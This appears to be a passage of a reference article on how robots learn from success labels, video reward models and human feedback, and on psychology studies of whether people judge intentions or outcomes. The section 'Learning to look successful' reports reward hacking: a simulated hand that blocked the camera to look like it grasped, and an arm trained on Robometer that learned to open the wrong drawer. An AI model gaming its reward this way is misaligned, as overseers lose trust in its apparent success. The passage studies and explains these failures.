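An outcome label penalizes damage only if the definition of success rules it out. In the espresso task, dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee counts as a failure. Amin and colleagues asked people to judge several aspects of each attempt, then combined the answers into one label. This discourages damage that people notice, but a 0 doesn't show what went wrong. In the box-folding task, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, and a good box finished one second too late would get the same label as a crushed one.

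Lucky successes and sound attempts that failed are a bigger problem for systems that imitate only successful attempts, as the fleet does. Such a system copies the lucky rim grip and ignores the handle attempt that the child ruined. Luck slows this kind of learning but doesn't stop it, as long as the better action succeeds more often. Four of the five successes used the handle, so a robot that copies them will choose the handle 80% of the time, up from 50%. If the success rates stay the same, another round raises this to about 94%.

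### Programs that judge success from video

A classifier like the one in HIL-SERL works for only one task. More general reward models use a video of any task and its instruction to estimate how well the robot did. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings that people had scored from 1 to 5. Its own model came closest to the human scores, with an average error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.902 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors varied widely between sets of recordings. On one set of videos of a two-armed robot, the RoboReward model's error was 1.394 points, which is enough to confuse a poor attempt with a fairly good one.

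Other models estimate progress throughout an attempt, and most of them use less human judgment. *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes recordings of demonstrations or successful attempts from 24 sources and assumes that later frames show more progress. Nobody scores the frames, so the only human judgment is that the whole recording shows the task done properly. Robometer, a model described in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), also learns from comparisons between whole attempts and predicts progress and success.

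Researchers often test a progress model by shuffling the frames of a video and checking whether its estimates recover the original order, as in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025). This is a weak test of agreement with people. A model could pass by recognising how late in an attempt a frame usually comes, and it might then give a high score to a robot that moves smoothly but pours the coffee onto the floor. *FLORA* (2026) notes that ordering the frames of successful attempts does not show that a model can detect failures. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the probabilities that a general-purpose model gives to its next words, and its benchmark includes a separate set of failures from 23 tasks.

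It is hard to identify the moments within an attempt when a robot fails. *FLORA* compared several models with people's judgments of 4,861 individual moments. Its own model found 53.3% of the moments that people had marked as failures, and no other model found more than 11.7%. However, *FLORA*'s model also marked about 11% of normal moments as failures. If one moment in 20 is a failure, about four out of five of the moments it marks will be normal.

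False successes can be even more harmful, because the robot learns to repeat them. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures, and a beginner robot succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts. The classifier will reward 19 real successes and 49 failures, so 72% of the rewards will be for failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a similar problem: as a program practised assembling a nut, the reward predicted by a video model kept rising, but the program never completed the task.

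### Learning to look successful

A robot can also learn behaviour that only looks like success. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. People could not judge depth from the flat image, so they rewarded what looked like a grasp. The algorithm reinforced whatever people approved of, so the robot could learn this behaviour without any intention to deceive them. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

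In a recent case, the misleading rewards came from a reward model, Robometer, instead of a person. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from HIL-SERL's) tested a simulated robot arm that was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the arm did so in 17.2% of attempts and opened only the upper drawer in another 14.1%. Training with Robometer's estimate of success as the reward raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened raised correct openings by 13.9 points and hardly changed wrong-drawer failures.

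They repeated the test on a physical arm, with policies trained in simulation and 120 trials of each kind.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other objects put back in the images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

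Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. One is whether the robot succeeds more often after training, which it did. The other is whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures little happened, so they were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

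The mathematics of this kind of training explains why both outcomes became more common. If training also keeps the robot close to its original behaviour, the ideal result is

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

where a larger β keeps the robot closer to how it started. Suppose 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve little, with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 1, the new shares are about 23%, 19% and 57%. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces.

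This rule can be used to test a reward model before training. The researchers compared the scores of each kind of failure with the scores of the attempts it could replace, and the prediction was correct in all nine of their studies. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. However, the test only covers kinds of failure that someone has already thought of and can recognise.

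A stricter test for success would not have helped much with the drawers. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the predicted chance of success is above 0.6. In one set of attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that test, compared with 73% of the real successes.

The remedy that worked was to redraw the images before scoring them, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. This is easy in simulation because the simulator records every object's position, but a robot learning in a real kitchen would need an accurate model of the room. The method also can't detect a false success that involves the right object, such as a hand that hides the cup it is supposed to grasp. And it hides damage to other objects. If the coffee robot smashed a plate on its way to the table, the redrawn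 image would show the plate intact.

A person standing next to the cabinet would notice the wrong drawer at once, and a second camera would have shown what the hand was doing in 2017. But even correct labels can miss side effects. When Luo and colleagues trained the arm with the simulator's own record, the share of attempts in which it opened the upper drawer rose by about 5 percentage points. In most of these additional cases the arm also opened the middle drawer, so the attempt counted as a success.

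## Do people judge the intention or the outcome?

Trainers who label a robot's attempts as successes or failures judge the outcome because the designer has asked them to. A trainer who is given a "good" button and a "bad" button, but no instructions, has to decide what to judge. If the robot's gripper slips and spills coffee, the trainer could press "good" because the plan was sensible or "bad" because the coffee spilled.

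Most of the evidence comes from how people judge each other. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from Massachusetts law. Two brothers each shoot at a man who has insulted their family. One means to kill him but misses, and can expect five to ten years in prison. The other only wants to frighten him but kills him by accident, and gets a mandatory life sentence. Philosophers call it moral luck when chance affects how people judge someone's behaviour.

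### Three dice and ten dollars

To find out whether ordinary people punish this way too, the researchers designed a game in which the result often differs from what a player was aiming for. One player, the allocator, divides $10 with another player, the responder, by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The first die gives the allocator all $10 on a roll of 1 to 4, splits the money evenly on a 5, and gives everything to the responder on a 6. The second die usually splits the money evenly, and the third usually gives everything to the responder, but any die can produce any of the three results.

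The choice of die therefore shows the allocator's intention, and the split is the outcome. In the coffee robot example, choosing a die is like selecting "set the cup down on the table", and the roll is like whether the gripper slips.

The responder could add up to $9 to the allocator's payoff or subtract up to $9 from it, at no cost to themselves. The experimenters never called this reward or punishment in the instructions. The change took effect in only one game in ten, so allocators had little reason to choose a fair die just to avoid punishment. Before learning what the allocator had done, each responder wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations of die and split.

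Of 30 responders, 11 considered only the outcome, 14 considered both the outcome and the choice of die, and none considered only the choice of die. The other five gave the full $9 every time. On average, responders gave allocators $4.29 less after a selfish split than after an even one, but only $1.47 less for choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one. They did not reliably give more for choosing the generous die than for choosing the fair one. Describing how a responder might treat someone who chose the generous die but rolled a selfish split, Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009), "I might actually tend to punish that behavior".

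Responders seem to have understood the odds, so confusion probably doesn't explain why some ignored the dice. When the researchers asked them to guess which die the allocator would choose, 28 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most likely result. Even the 14 who took the choice of die into account, and so clearly understood it, reacted more strongly to a selfish split ($4.18) than to a selfish choice of die ($1.85).

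### How much of this is about fairness?

A responder who receives nothing might take money from the allocator just to make the final amounts more equal. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues had another 30 pairs play with a single die that was equally likely to produce each split. The allocator had no choice, so responders had no reason to blame them. Responders still gave $2.17 less after a selfish split than after an even one, and $2.53 more after a generous split.

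About half of the $4.29 therefore came from evening out the money. The remaining $2.12, which the researchers call the control effect, appeared only when the allocator had some control over the result. In a third version of the game, the allocator chose the split directly.

| Part of the response | Selfish compared with even | Generous compared with even |
|---|---|---|
| Evening out the money | −$2.17 | +$2.53 |
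| Control effect: a result the allocator partly controlled | −$2.12 | No reliable effect |
| Intention effect: the choice of die | −$1.47 | No reliable effect |
| Total response when the allocator decided the split | −$5.77 | +$2.33 |

The three effects in the first column add up to about $5.80, very close to the response in the third version.

A trainer and a robot have no money to even out, so the control effect is the better guide to how people might treat a robot. It is still larger than the intention effect, but the gap is much smaller than the original one between $4.29 and $1.47. It also applied only to bad results. Responders held allocators responsible for an unlucky selfish split, but gave no credit for a generous split beyond what evening out the money would explain.

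Responders were also judging their own losses. Someone watching a robot may lose only a cup of coffee, so they might care less about the outcome. Cushman and colleagues argue that responders lost just as much when the allocator had no choice, so the loss alone can't explain the control effect.

### Punishing a partner or replacing one

Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, asked whether people give outcomes the same weight when they can end the relationship instead of punishing. They recruited 117 people aged 18 to 23 and used a simpler game with $4 and two dice.

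| Die | Allocator gets $4, responder gets nothing | Each gets $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish die | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Fair die | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

An allocator who chose the fair die did the best they could for the responder, but the die would still produce a selfish split a third of the time.

The 62 responders were in two groups of 31. One group could raise or lower the allocator's payoff by up to $2, again at no cost, and this change took effect one time in twelve. The other group could not change the payoff, but could choose whether to play a second round with the same allocator or a new one. Everyone responded to all four combinations of die and split.

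| | Could reward or punish | Could keep or replace the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the choice of die | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| Responded to the split | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Responded to neither | 12 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Regression weight of the choice | 0.61 | −3.47 |
| Regression weight of the split | 0.61 | −0.67 |

Some people responded to both factors, so the first three numbers in each column add up to more than 31. In the first group, only 19 people responded to either one, so at least nine of them must have responded to both.

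A regression weight measures how much a factor changes the response when the other factor stays the same. For rewards and punishments, the two weights were equal. In the second column, the response was a choice between two options, so the weights are on a different scale and can be compared only with each other. Choosing the selfish die multiplied the odds of being replaced by about 32, whereas a selfish split doubled them. The effect of the split could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

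The comparison between the groups is less clear, because 12 people in the first group treated every case alike. Nine of them always gave the full $2, and one explained that it cost nothing to be generous. Without these 12 and the three people in the second group who also treated every case alike, 74% of the first group responded to the split, compared with 29% of the second, and the groups did not differ reliably in how many responded to the choice. With them included, the groups differed reliably only in how many responded to the choice (45% against 77%). Martin and Cushman then added hypothetical answers from 54 allocators, who had also filled in the responder's form. In this larger sample, both differences were reliable whether or not they left out the people who treated every case alike.

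Part of the difference may come from people wanting to even out the money, since taking $2 from an allocator makes the payoffs more equal and switching partners does not. The 2015 study had no version in which the allocator lacked a choice, so it can't show how much of the 0.61 weight for the split comes from that motive. The earlier game suggests it could be a large part.

Martin and Cushman explain the pattern by the purpose of each response. Someone choosing a partner needs to predict how the partner will behave, and a deliberate choice is better evidence of this than a roll of the dice. Punishment is meant to change behaviour, and they suggest that punishing even an accident can teach. A person using the remote control is like someone punishing, while a person deciding whether to return the robot to the shop is like someone choosing a partner. The same owner could reasonably press "bad"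 after an unlucky spill and still keep the robot.

Neither version of the game closely resembles training, in which a person responds to the same learner again and again. In a pilot version, responders could reward or punish the allocator and then played a second round with the same allocator. They hardly rewarded or punished, because they expected the allocator to retaliate. A trainer has no reason to fear retaliation from a robot that only learns from each press.

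The weight people give to intention and outcome also depends on how serious the outcome is. *Which Matters More* found that when people blamed someone else for minor harm, intention had more weight than outcome (0.53 against 0.35). For severe harm, the two weights were similar (0.33 for intention and 0.38 for outcome). When people blamed themselves, outcome had more weight for both minor and severe harm. If trainers judge robots the same way, they might forgive a robot for spilling a few drops after a good plan but not for scalding someone after the same plan.

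### The same accident by a person and by a machine

The dice games involved only people. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared judgments of people and machines in dozens of short written scenarios. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. The 5,904 participants, all in the United States, read a randomly chosen version, and about 150 to 200 people judged each one.

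In one scenario, an excavator digs through a grave that nobody knew was there. People rated the action as more harmful and more morally wrong when the excavator was autonomous than when a human was driving it. In another, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits someone. People judged a self-driving car more harshly than a human driver and rated its action as more intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see such an accident as bad luck when a human is in control and as an error when a machine is.

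To find a general pattern, they used more than 27,000 individual responses to predict how wrong people considered an action, *W*, from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) they considered it. Each rating runs from 0 to 1. Apart from a constant, the results were

Machine: *W* = 0.345*H* − 0.168*I* + 0.303*HI*

H: *W* = 0.182*H* − 0.163*I* + 0.513*HI*

The last term measures how much harm and intention reinforce each other. If an action is completely unintentional (*I* = 0), raising the harm from none to extreme increases the predicted wrongness by 0.345 for a machine and 0.182 for a person. If the harm is serious (*H* = 0.8), changing the action from completely unintentional to fully intentional adds about 0.25 for a person and 0.07 for a machine. Harm raises the predicted wrongness more for machines than for people unless the action seems highly intentional (*I* above about 0.78).

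The book's summary is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Hidalgo goes further in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, saying that intent is irrelevant to how people judge machines. The equation doesn't support this stronger claim, since intention still makes serious harm by a machine seem worse.

The method also differs from that of the dice games, in which the researchers controlled the choice and the outcome separately. Hidalgo and colleagues used each participant's own ratings of harm and intention, which can influence each other and can also depend on whether a person or a machine acted. They call their assumption that the ratings can be used together in this way "heroic". The equations show which ratings vary together, but not what would happen if a machine made the same choice and only luck changed the outcome.

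One set of scenarios does vary only the luck. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between two plans. One plan is certain to save half the town. The other has a 50% chance of saving everyone, but if it fails, many people die. Separate groups read that the decision-maker took the gamble and failed, took it and succeeded, or chose the safe plan.

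When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, although they considered the two decisions equally intentional. When it succeeded and saved the whole town, they still preferred the politician, which suggests that people don't judge machines purely by outcomes. With the safe plan, they judged the two about equally.

In scenarios about unfair hiring or university admissions, however, people judged humans more harshly than machines, and they also gave humans more credit for correcting the unfairness.

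### Machines that seem able to plan

People may judge machines differently because they think machines have different mental abilities. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this with 625 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read nine scenarios about "Alice", most of them adapted from the book. One group read that Alice was a human. The other four groups read that she was a machine with high or low agency (the ability to plan and act) and high or low experience (the ability to feel).

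Describing the machine as able to feel made no consistent difference. Describing it as able to plan and act made people judge it more like a human. The simplified equations, which keep only the effects that appeared in both versions of the analysis, are

H: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*

Machine with high agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*

Machine with low agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*

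The predicted wrongness of a completely unintentional accident with a harm rating of 0.8 is 0.32 for a human, 0.37 for a high-agency machine and 0.50 for a low-agency machine. Describing the machine as able to plan removed most of the extra blame it received compared with a human, but intention mattered even for the low-agency machine.

This could affect training, because how a company describes a robot might change what its owner punishes. A robot that announces its next action, as the prototype for Nexi did, might also seem better able to plan, which might make its trainer more forgiving of slips. The experiment did not test this, since its participants only read about Alice.

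### Does the pattern hold up?

Other studies confirm that outcomes affect judgments, but often find no sign that they matter more for machines than for people. The study closest to robot training, *Ain’t blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), used real rewards and penalties. One person delegated a risky investment to another, who could make the decision alone or leave it to an algorithm. The first person then rewarded or penalised the second, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out. The outcome strongly influenced the reward or penalty, whether the human or the algorithm had made the decision. However, the reward always went to a human, so the study does not show how people would reward an algorithm.

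In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their university course topics. The procedure was the same in both cases. People's reactions depended on whether they liked the result, not on who had supposedly made the decision.

Two studies contradict the pattern more directly. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) varied whether the decision-maker was a human, a company or a robot, whether it knew of the risk, and whether harm followed. When harm occurred, people blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not, the reverse of the usual outcome bias. That last difference was small, and it just reached statistical significance when the robot knew of the risk (*p* = 0.047) but was not significant when the robot did not know (*p* = 0.078).

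In the other study, *When AI is Fairer Than Humans*, when people benefited from an unfair decision, they rated the decision-maker as fairer and more moral. The good outcome distorted their judgment less when the decision-maker was an AI than when it was a human.

Small changes of wording can also reverse the results. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* first used scenarios that described what the robot or human was thinking, and people considered a human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people gave both robots and humans more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, and rated the good consequences as more intentional. A trainer watching a robot doesn't read a description of its thoughts, so the second version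 may be a better guide to how trainers judge.

Researchers also disagree about how much people blame machines overall. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes conflicting results even for cars. In one earlier experiment, people blamed the automated system less than the human when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

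In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI a harmless goal, and the AI chose a harmful method that achieved it but lost money. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it was better able to foresee the loss. Their answers do not show whether they were judging the AI's choice or its result, because both were bad.

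The evidence that outcomes influence reward and punishment is much stronger than the evidence that people hold machines to a special standard. Researchers found the effect of outcomes in games where they controlled choice and luck separately. The evidence for a special standard comes mostly from written scenarios, and several studies contradict it.

### From verdicts to button presses

The participants in these experiments judged written stories or changed another person's payoff in a game. None of them were training a robot. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that reactions to written scenarios may not carry over to real robots. A trainer may press a button hundreds of times, and can change strategy after seeing whether the robot improves.

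Trainers also know less about intentions than the responders in the dice games, who knew exactly which die the allocator had chosen. A trainer usually has to guess what the robot intended, and a cup that slips from the gripper can look much like one the robot let go of too early. Martin and Cushman describe a theory that people use a bad outcome as evidence of a bad intention, for example by assuming that a driver who crashed must have been reckless. A trainer who reasons this way may punish the robot because of a spill while believing that they are punishing a bad intention. The dice games could therefore underestimate how much outcomes affect trainers.

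Experiments with human trainers offer only indirect evidence. People who taught Deep TAMER to bowl waited for the pins to fall before giving feedback, but a good throw usually knocks down more pins, so they may have used the result to judge the throw. People who trained virtual dogs for Ho and colleagues never saw a dog do something by accident. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the robot arm's plans and movements did vary separately, but people responded by pushing the arm rather than by giving rewards.

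A direct test would combine the dice game with robot training. The robot could announce its choice, such as "set the cup down" or "let go", so that the trainer knew its intention. Researchers would make some good choices fail and some bad ones succeed at random, and would tell the trainer how often this happens. They could compare the trainer's presses across the four combinations of choice and result. To separate the robot's responsibility from the trainer's annoyance at the mess, they would also need trials where the robot had no choice, as in the 2009 game.

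## Which teaches a robot more, rewarding the intention or the outcome?

People seem inclined to punish bad outcomes, but a designer can ask trainers to ignore the outcome and judge the plan. No experiment seems to have compared the two methods with the same robot and trainers. Which method works better should depend mostly on how much luck affects the results and how well the trainer understands the task.

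### The case for rewarding the intention

Suppose the coffee robot chooses the right place to set the cup down, but the coffee spills anyway a third of the time. A trainer who rewards the intention gives this choice +1 every time, while a trainer who rewards the outcome sometimes gives it +1 and sometimes −1, so the robot needs many attempts to learn that the choice is good.

A trainer who rewards intentions and can see the robot's plan can also punish a harmful plan before the robot acts on it. A trainer who rewards outcomes has to wait for an accident, which can take a long time if accidents are rare. Suppose carrying the cup over a child's head causes a scald one time in 1,000. The robot would have to do it about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of causing at least one scald, and every safe delivery before the first scald would earn +1.

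Rewarding outcomes is also difficult when there is risk, because someone has to decide how bad each outcome is compared with the others. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These numbers put the outcomes in the right order. But a drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a car that maximises reward would take the drive, while most people would stay parked. The penalty for a crash would have to be greater than 90 for the car to stay parked too.

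This problem is common. Knox and colleagues checked nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, and seven of them gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking space. The coffee robot would have a similar problem if it got +1 for a delivery, −1 for a spill and 0 for doing nothing, because it would attempt any delivery with a better than even chance of success. A trainer who judges plans can press "bad" when a plan looks reckless, without working out how large the penalty for a spill should be.

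### The case for rewarding the outcome

To reward a robot's intention, a trainer has to know what it was, whereas rewarding the outcome only requires the trainer to see what happened. People seem to make a similar trade-off when they judge each other. Kupfer (2026) argues in *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgment, that the weight people give to someone's state of mind depends on the advantages and disadvantages of considering it.

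The trainer also has to know which intentions are good. Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and cites similar advice from two standard textbooks on artificial intelligence. Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. The designer could give −1 for every step until the robot arrives, so that the total reward measures how long it took, or give −1 only for steps that don't lead towards the goal. The second method rewards the moves the designer considers good, and it produces the same behaviour if the designer is right about them. If the designer is mistaken, or if someone later moves the goal, the second method will teach the robot to go the wrong way, while the first will still be correct.

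The same thing can happen with a live trainer. Someone who always approves of carrying the cup by its rim will teach the robot to hold it that way, however often the coffee spills. Outcomes would reveal the mistake. Rewarding outcomes can also lead a robot to methods its trainer would never have thought of. Knox says learning from long-term reward is harder to get right than learning from demonstrations or preferences, but could take a system far beyond what people can demonstrate or recognise as better. The robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than any of its human demonstrations is a small example.

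### Luck against the trainer's mistakes

The following example is this reference's own, but its odds come from the dice in Martin and Cushman's game. The coffee robot can put the cup on the table from the front, which works two times in three, or from the side, which works one time in three. The outcome-based reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a spill.

If a choice succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 2/9 for both choices. After *n* tries of each, the expected gap between their average rewards is 1/3, and the standard deviation of that gap is

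√(2/(9*n*) + 2/(9*n*)) = 2/(3√*n*)

After one try of each, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.67, twice the expected gap of 1/3. After *n* tries of each, two standard deviations equal 4/(3√*n*), which matches the expected gap when *n* is 16. The robot therefore has to make 32 attempts, spilling 16 cups of coffee on average.

| Tries of each choice | Better choice has earned more | The two are level | Worse choice has earned more |
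|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 4 | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| 16 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

A trainer who knows the odds and rewards the choice can reward the front more than the side from the first try, so the robot needs to try each only once. If the robot announces its plans, it doesn't need to try them at all.

The number of tries depends on how similar the choices are. If they succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, the same calculation gives

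*n* = 4[*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

To tell which of two choices is better, a robot needs to try each one 100 times if they work 90% and 80% of the time, but only once if they work 95% and 5% of the time. Luck is therefore a serious problem when the robot is choosing between two fairly good methods, but it hardly matters when one of them rarely works. These figures assume that the robot learns about each choice separately. A value function that also learns from similar situations may need fewer tries of each choice.

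A slightly mistaken trainer might believe that the front works 57% of the time, when the true figure is 67%, and reward that choice with 0.57 each time. One way to compare this reward with the average outcome is by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. The trainer's error is 0.1² = 0.01, however many times the robot tries. The error of the average outcome after *n* tries is 2/(9*n*), which shrinks with every try. The two are equal when *n* is about 22, and after that the average outcome is more accurate.

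| Error in the trainer's estimate | Tries before the average outcome is more accurate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 89 |
| 0.1 | About 22 |
| 0.2 | About 6 |

A trainer with a less accurate estimate can still make the right choice. One who believes that the front works 57% of the time will still prefer it to the side, which works 33% of the time, so the robot will learn the right behaviour. The error would matter if a third method worked 60% of the time, because the trainer might then teach the robot to use it instead of the front. The worst case is a trainer who believes that the side works better than the front. A robot that learns only from this trainer's judgment of its plans will keep spilling two cups in three, while one that learns from outcomes will probably find the better method after 16 tries of each.

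A robot could also use both. If the trainer's estimates are typically off by about 0.1, and are as likely to be too high as too low, each estimate is about as accurate as the average outcome of 22 tries. After *n* tries, the best combination gives the average outcome a weight of *n*/(*n* + 22) and the trainer's estimate the rest. At first the robot relies almost entirely on the trainer. After 22 tries it weights the two equally, and the mean squared error is half what it would be with either alone.

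### Choosing well and executing well

So far, the spills in this example have been outside the robot's control. But if the coffee spills because the robot's grip is weak, it might be able to learn a better one. Suppose the robot chooses the right spot 90% of the time, its grip holds two times in three, and the coffee arrives only if both go well. The robot then succeeds 60% of the time. Perfect choices would raise this to 67%, whereas a perfect grip would raise it to 90%.

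Rewarding the intention can improve only the robot's choices. If the robot plans correctly but its grip slips, a reward for the plan gives it no information about the grip. A trainer who presses "good" after every such slip will end up with a robot that always picks the right spot but still drops a third of the cups.

Rewarding the outcome can improve the grip, but only if the robot's software controls how it grips. A robot that selects from a few fixed actions, as Nexi did, can't adjust how it carries them out. The model that Amin and colleagues trained controls the arm's movements directly, so success labels can change how the arm moves as well as what it tries to do. The software therefore determines what counts as a choice and what counts as execution. A slip is bad luck if the program only selects "set the cup down", but it may result from a bad choice if the program decides how hard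 the fingers should squeeze.

*Punishment leads to greater sensorimotor learning but less movement variability* (Roth, 2024) reports two experiments in which people's movements varied less with punishment than with reward. Punishment may not steady a robot's arm in the same way, because a robot's response to a negative reward depends on its algorithm.

An experiment with people also suggests how researchers could study these effects separately in robots. In *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*, participants had to aim straight at a target and ignore a cursor that veered off by 3.5 degrees whatever they did. The researchers kept this error the same and varied only whether the cursor hit the target. A robot experiment could repeat the same plan and small slip, and vary only whether coffee spills.

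### Does punishing an accident teach care?

Fiery Cushman, the psychologist behind the dice games, argues that punishing accidents is useful because people learn from it. He told the Harvard Gazette that it may teach others when to "watch out". Someone who causes harm by accident may not know they are causing it, or may not be trying hard to avoid it, and punishment gives them a reason to change. In a research grant report on the database Grantome, Cushman gives the example of a child who accidentally breaks a plate while setting the table. A mild scolding might still teach the child to be more careful.

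This argument supports outcome-based reward in the cases where intention-based reward fails. The child's plan to set the table was fine, but they carried the plate badly. Scolding works here because the child saw the plate slip and knows that's what the scolding is about. A robot that receives only a number may learn to stop setting the table, because the number doesn't identify the mistake.

The argument is also limited because punishment can't teach someone to change what they can't control. Grantome's example is a person who drops a plate during a seizure. If punishment exists to teach, people should punish such accidents less. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, tested this with written stories. In one story, a doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem with option A, which has a 66% chance of curing the patient, or option B, which has a 33% chance.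 The doctor will be able to publish a prestigious paper if the treatment fails, and so has a selfish reason to choose B. In one version, the doctor chooses A. In the other, the patient turns out to be allergic to the medicine for B, so the doctor has to use A. The patient isn't cured in either version.

In an experiment with 857 people, those who read about doctors and others who had a choice recommended slightly more punishment than those who read about people who had no choice (an average of 2.53 against 2.18, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation). Yet other participants rated the people who had a choice as having better moral character. This fits Martin and Cushman's explanation of the dice game, although this experiment measured judgments of character instead of the choice of a partner.

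However, the doctor who had a choice had already made the best one, so it isn't clear what the punishment would teach. In another version of the story, option B was a placebo with no chance of curing the patient, and people still punished the doctor more for freely choosing A. Similarly, Martin and Cushman concede in their paper on the dice game that there was nothing to teach a player who had chosen the fair die, and that punishing an unlucky roll might even make that player less generous. Their explanation is that the desire to punish is mostly a desire for retribution, which people evolved to have because punishment usually teaches, even though it can misfire.

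A run of spills could make the coffee robot switch to the worse approach. Suppose it earns +1 for a success and −1 for a spill, and accurately predicts an average reward of 0.33 for setting the cup down from the front and −0.33 for doing it from the side. Like the TAMER robot, it adjusts a prediction by a fifth of the error after each press. With each spill in a row from the front, the predicted reward for that approach falls, first to 0.07, then to −0.15, −0.32 and −0.45. After the fourth spill, the prediction is lower than the one for the side approach, so the robot switches. The chance that any given four tries from the front all end in spills is one in 81. If the robot adjusted its predictions by half of each error, it would switch after two spills in a row.

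Punishing a robot for accidents beyond its control causes less predictable problems. If a child is equally likely to knock the table whatever the robot does, the punishments will on average lower the reward it predicts for each action by the same amount. This doesn't change which action the robot prefers in the long run, but it adds noise in the short run because some actions will happen to be punished more than others.

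Martin and Cushman give another reason why people might have evolved to punish without calculating whether it will help. If someone punishes only when punishment works, a stubborn partner can escape it by refusing to learn. Someone who punishes every bad outcome is harder to manipulate. A robot with a fixed learning rule can't refuse to learn in order to make its trainer give up, so the trainer loses nothing by withholding punishment when the robot made the best choice and carried it out as well as it could.

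Some philosophers doubt that this account gives intention enough importance, even among people. Gibson (2026) argues that theories about changing a partner's behaviour neglect the importance of choosing partners, which would have required people to consider intentions from the start. The psychologists' experiments tested punishment for bad outcomes, and Martin and Cushman leave open whether control has the same effect on rewards for good ones. This gap matters for robot training, where most feedback is positive.

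### The test that seems never to have appeared

Cushman's argument depends on whether the person punished learns anything, but all of this evidence is about when people punish. In a research proposal summarised on Grantome, he planned to use games of darts and dice to test whether people learn better when someone punishes them for the outcome of an accident or for their intention. If people learned more from being punished for the outcome, that would help explain why punishing accidents is so common.

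The results do not seem to have been published. The closing report on the two-year grant, which ended in 2014, describes the research on partner choice and control but no test of learning. The abstract of Martin's doctoral thesis, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), doesn't mention one either. No such test appears in the titles on a list of Martin's papers from 2020 or in Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) for Cushman, though a paper could include a result that its title doesn't mention. Without a published result, the claim that punishing accidents teaches care is a plausible explanation of people's behaviour, but there is little direct evidence that punishing accidents is a good way to teach.

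Even a clear result might not apply to robots. A person playing darts knows where they aimed and sees where the dart landed, so they can tell whether to aim somewhere else or throw more carefully. A robot can do the same only if its software records the plan and the movement separately.

### Step-by-step and final-answer rewards in language models

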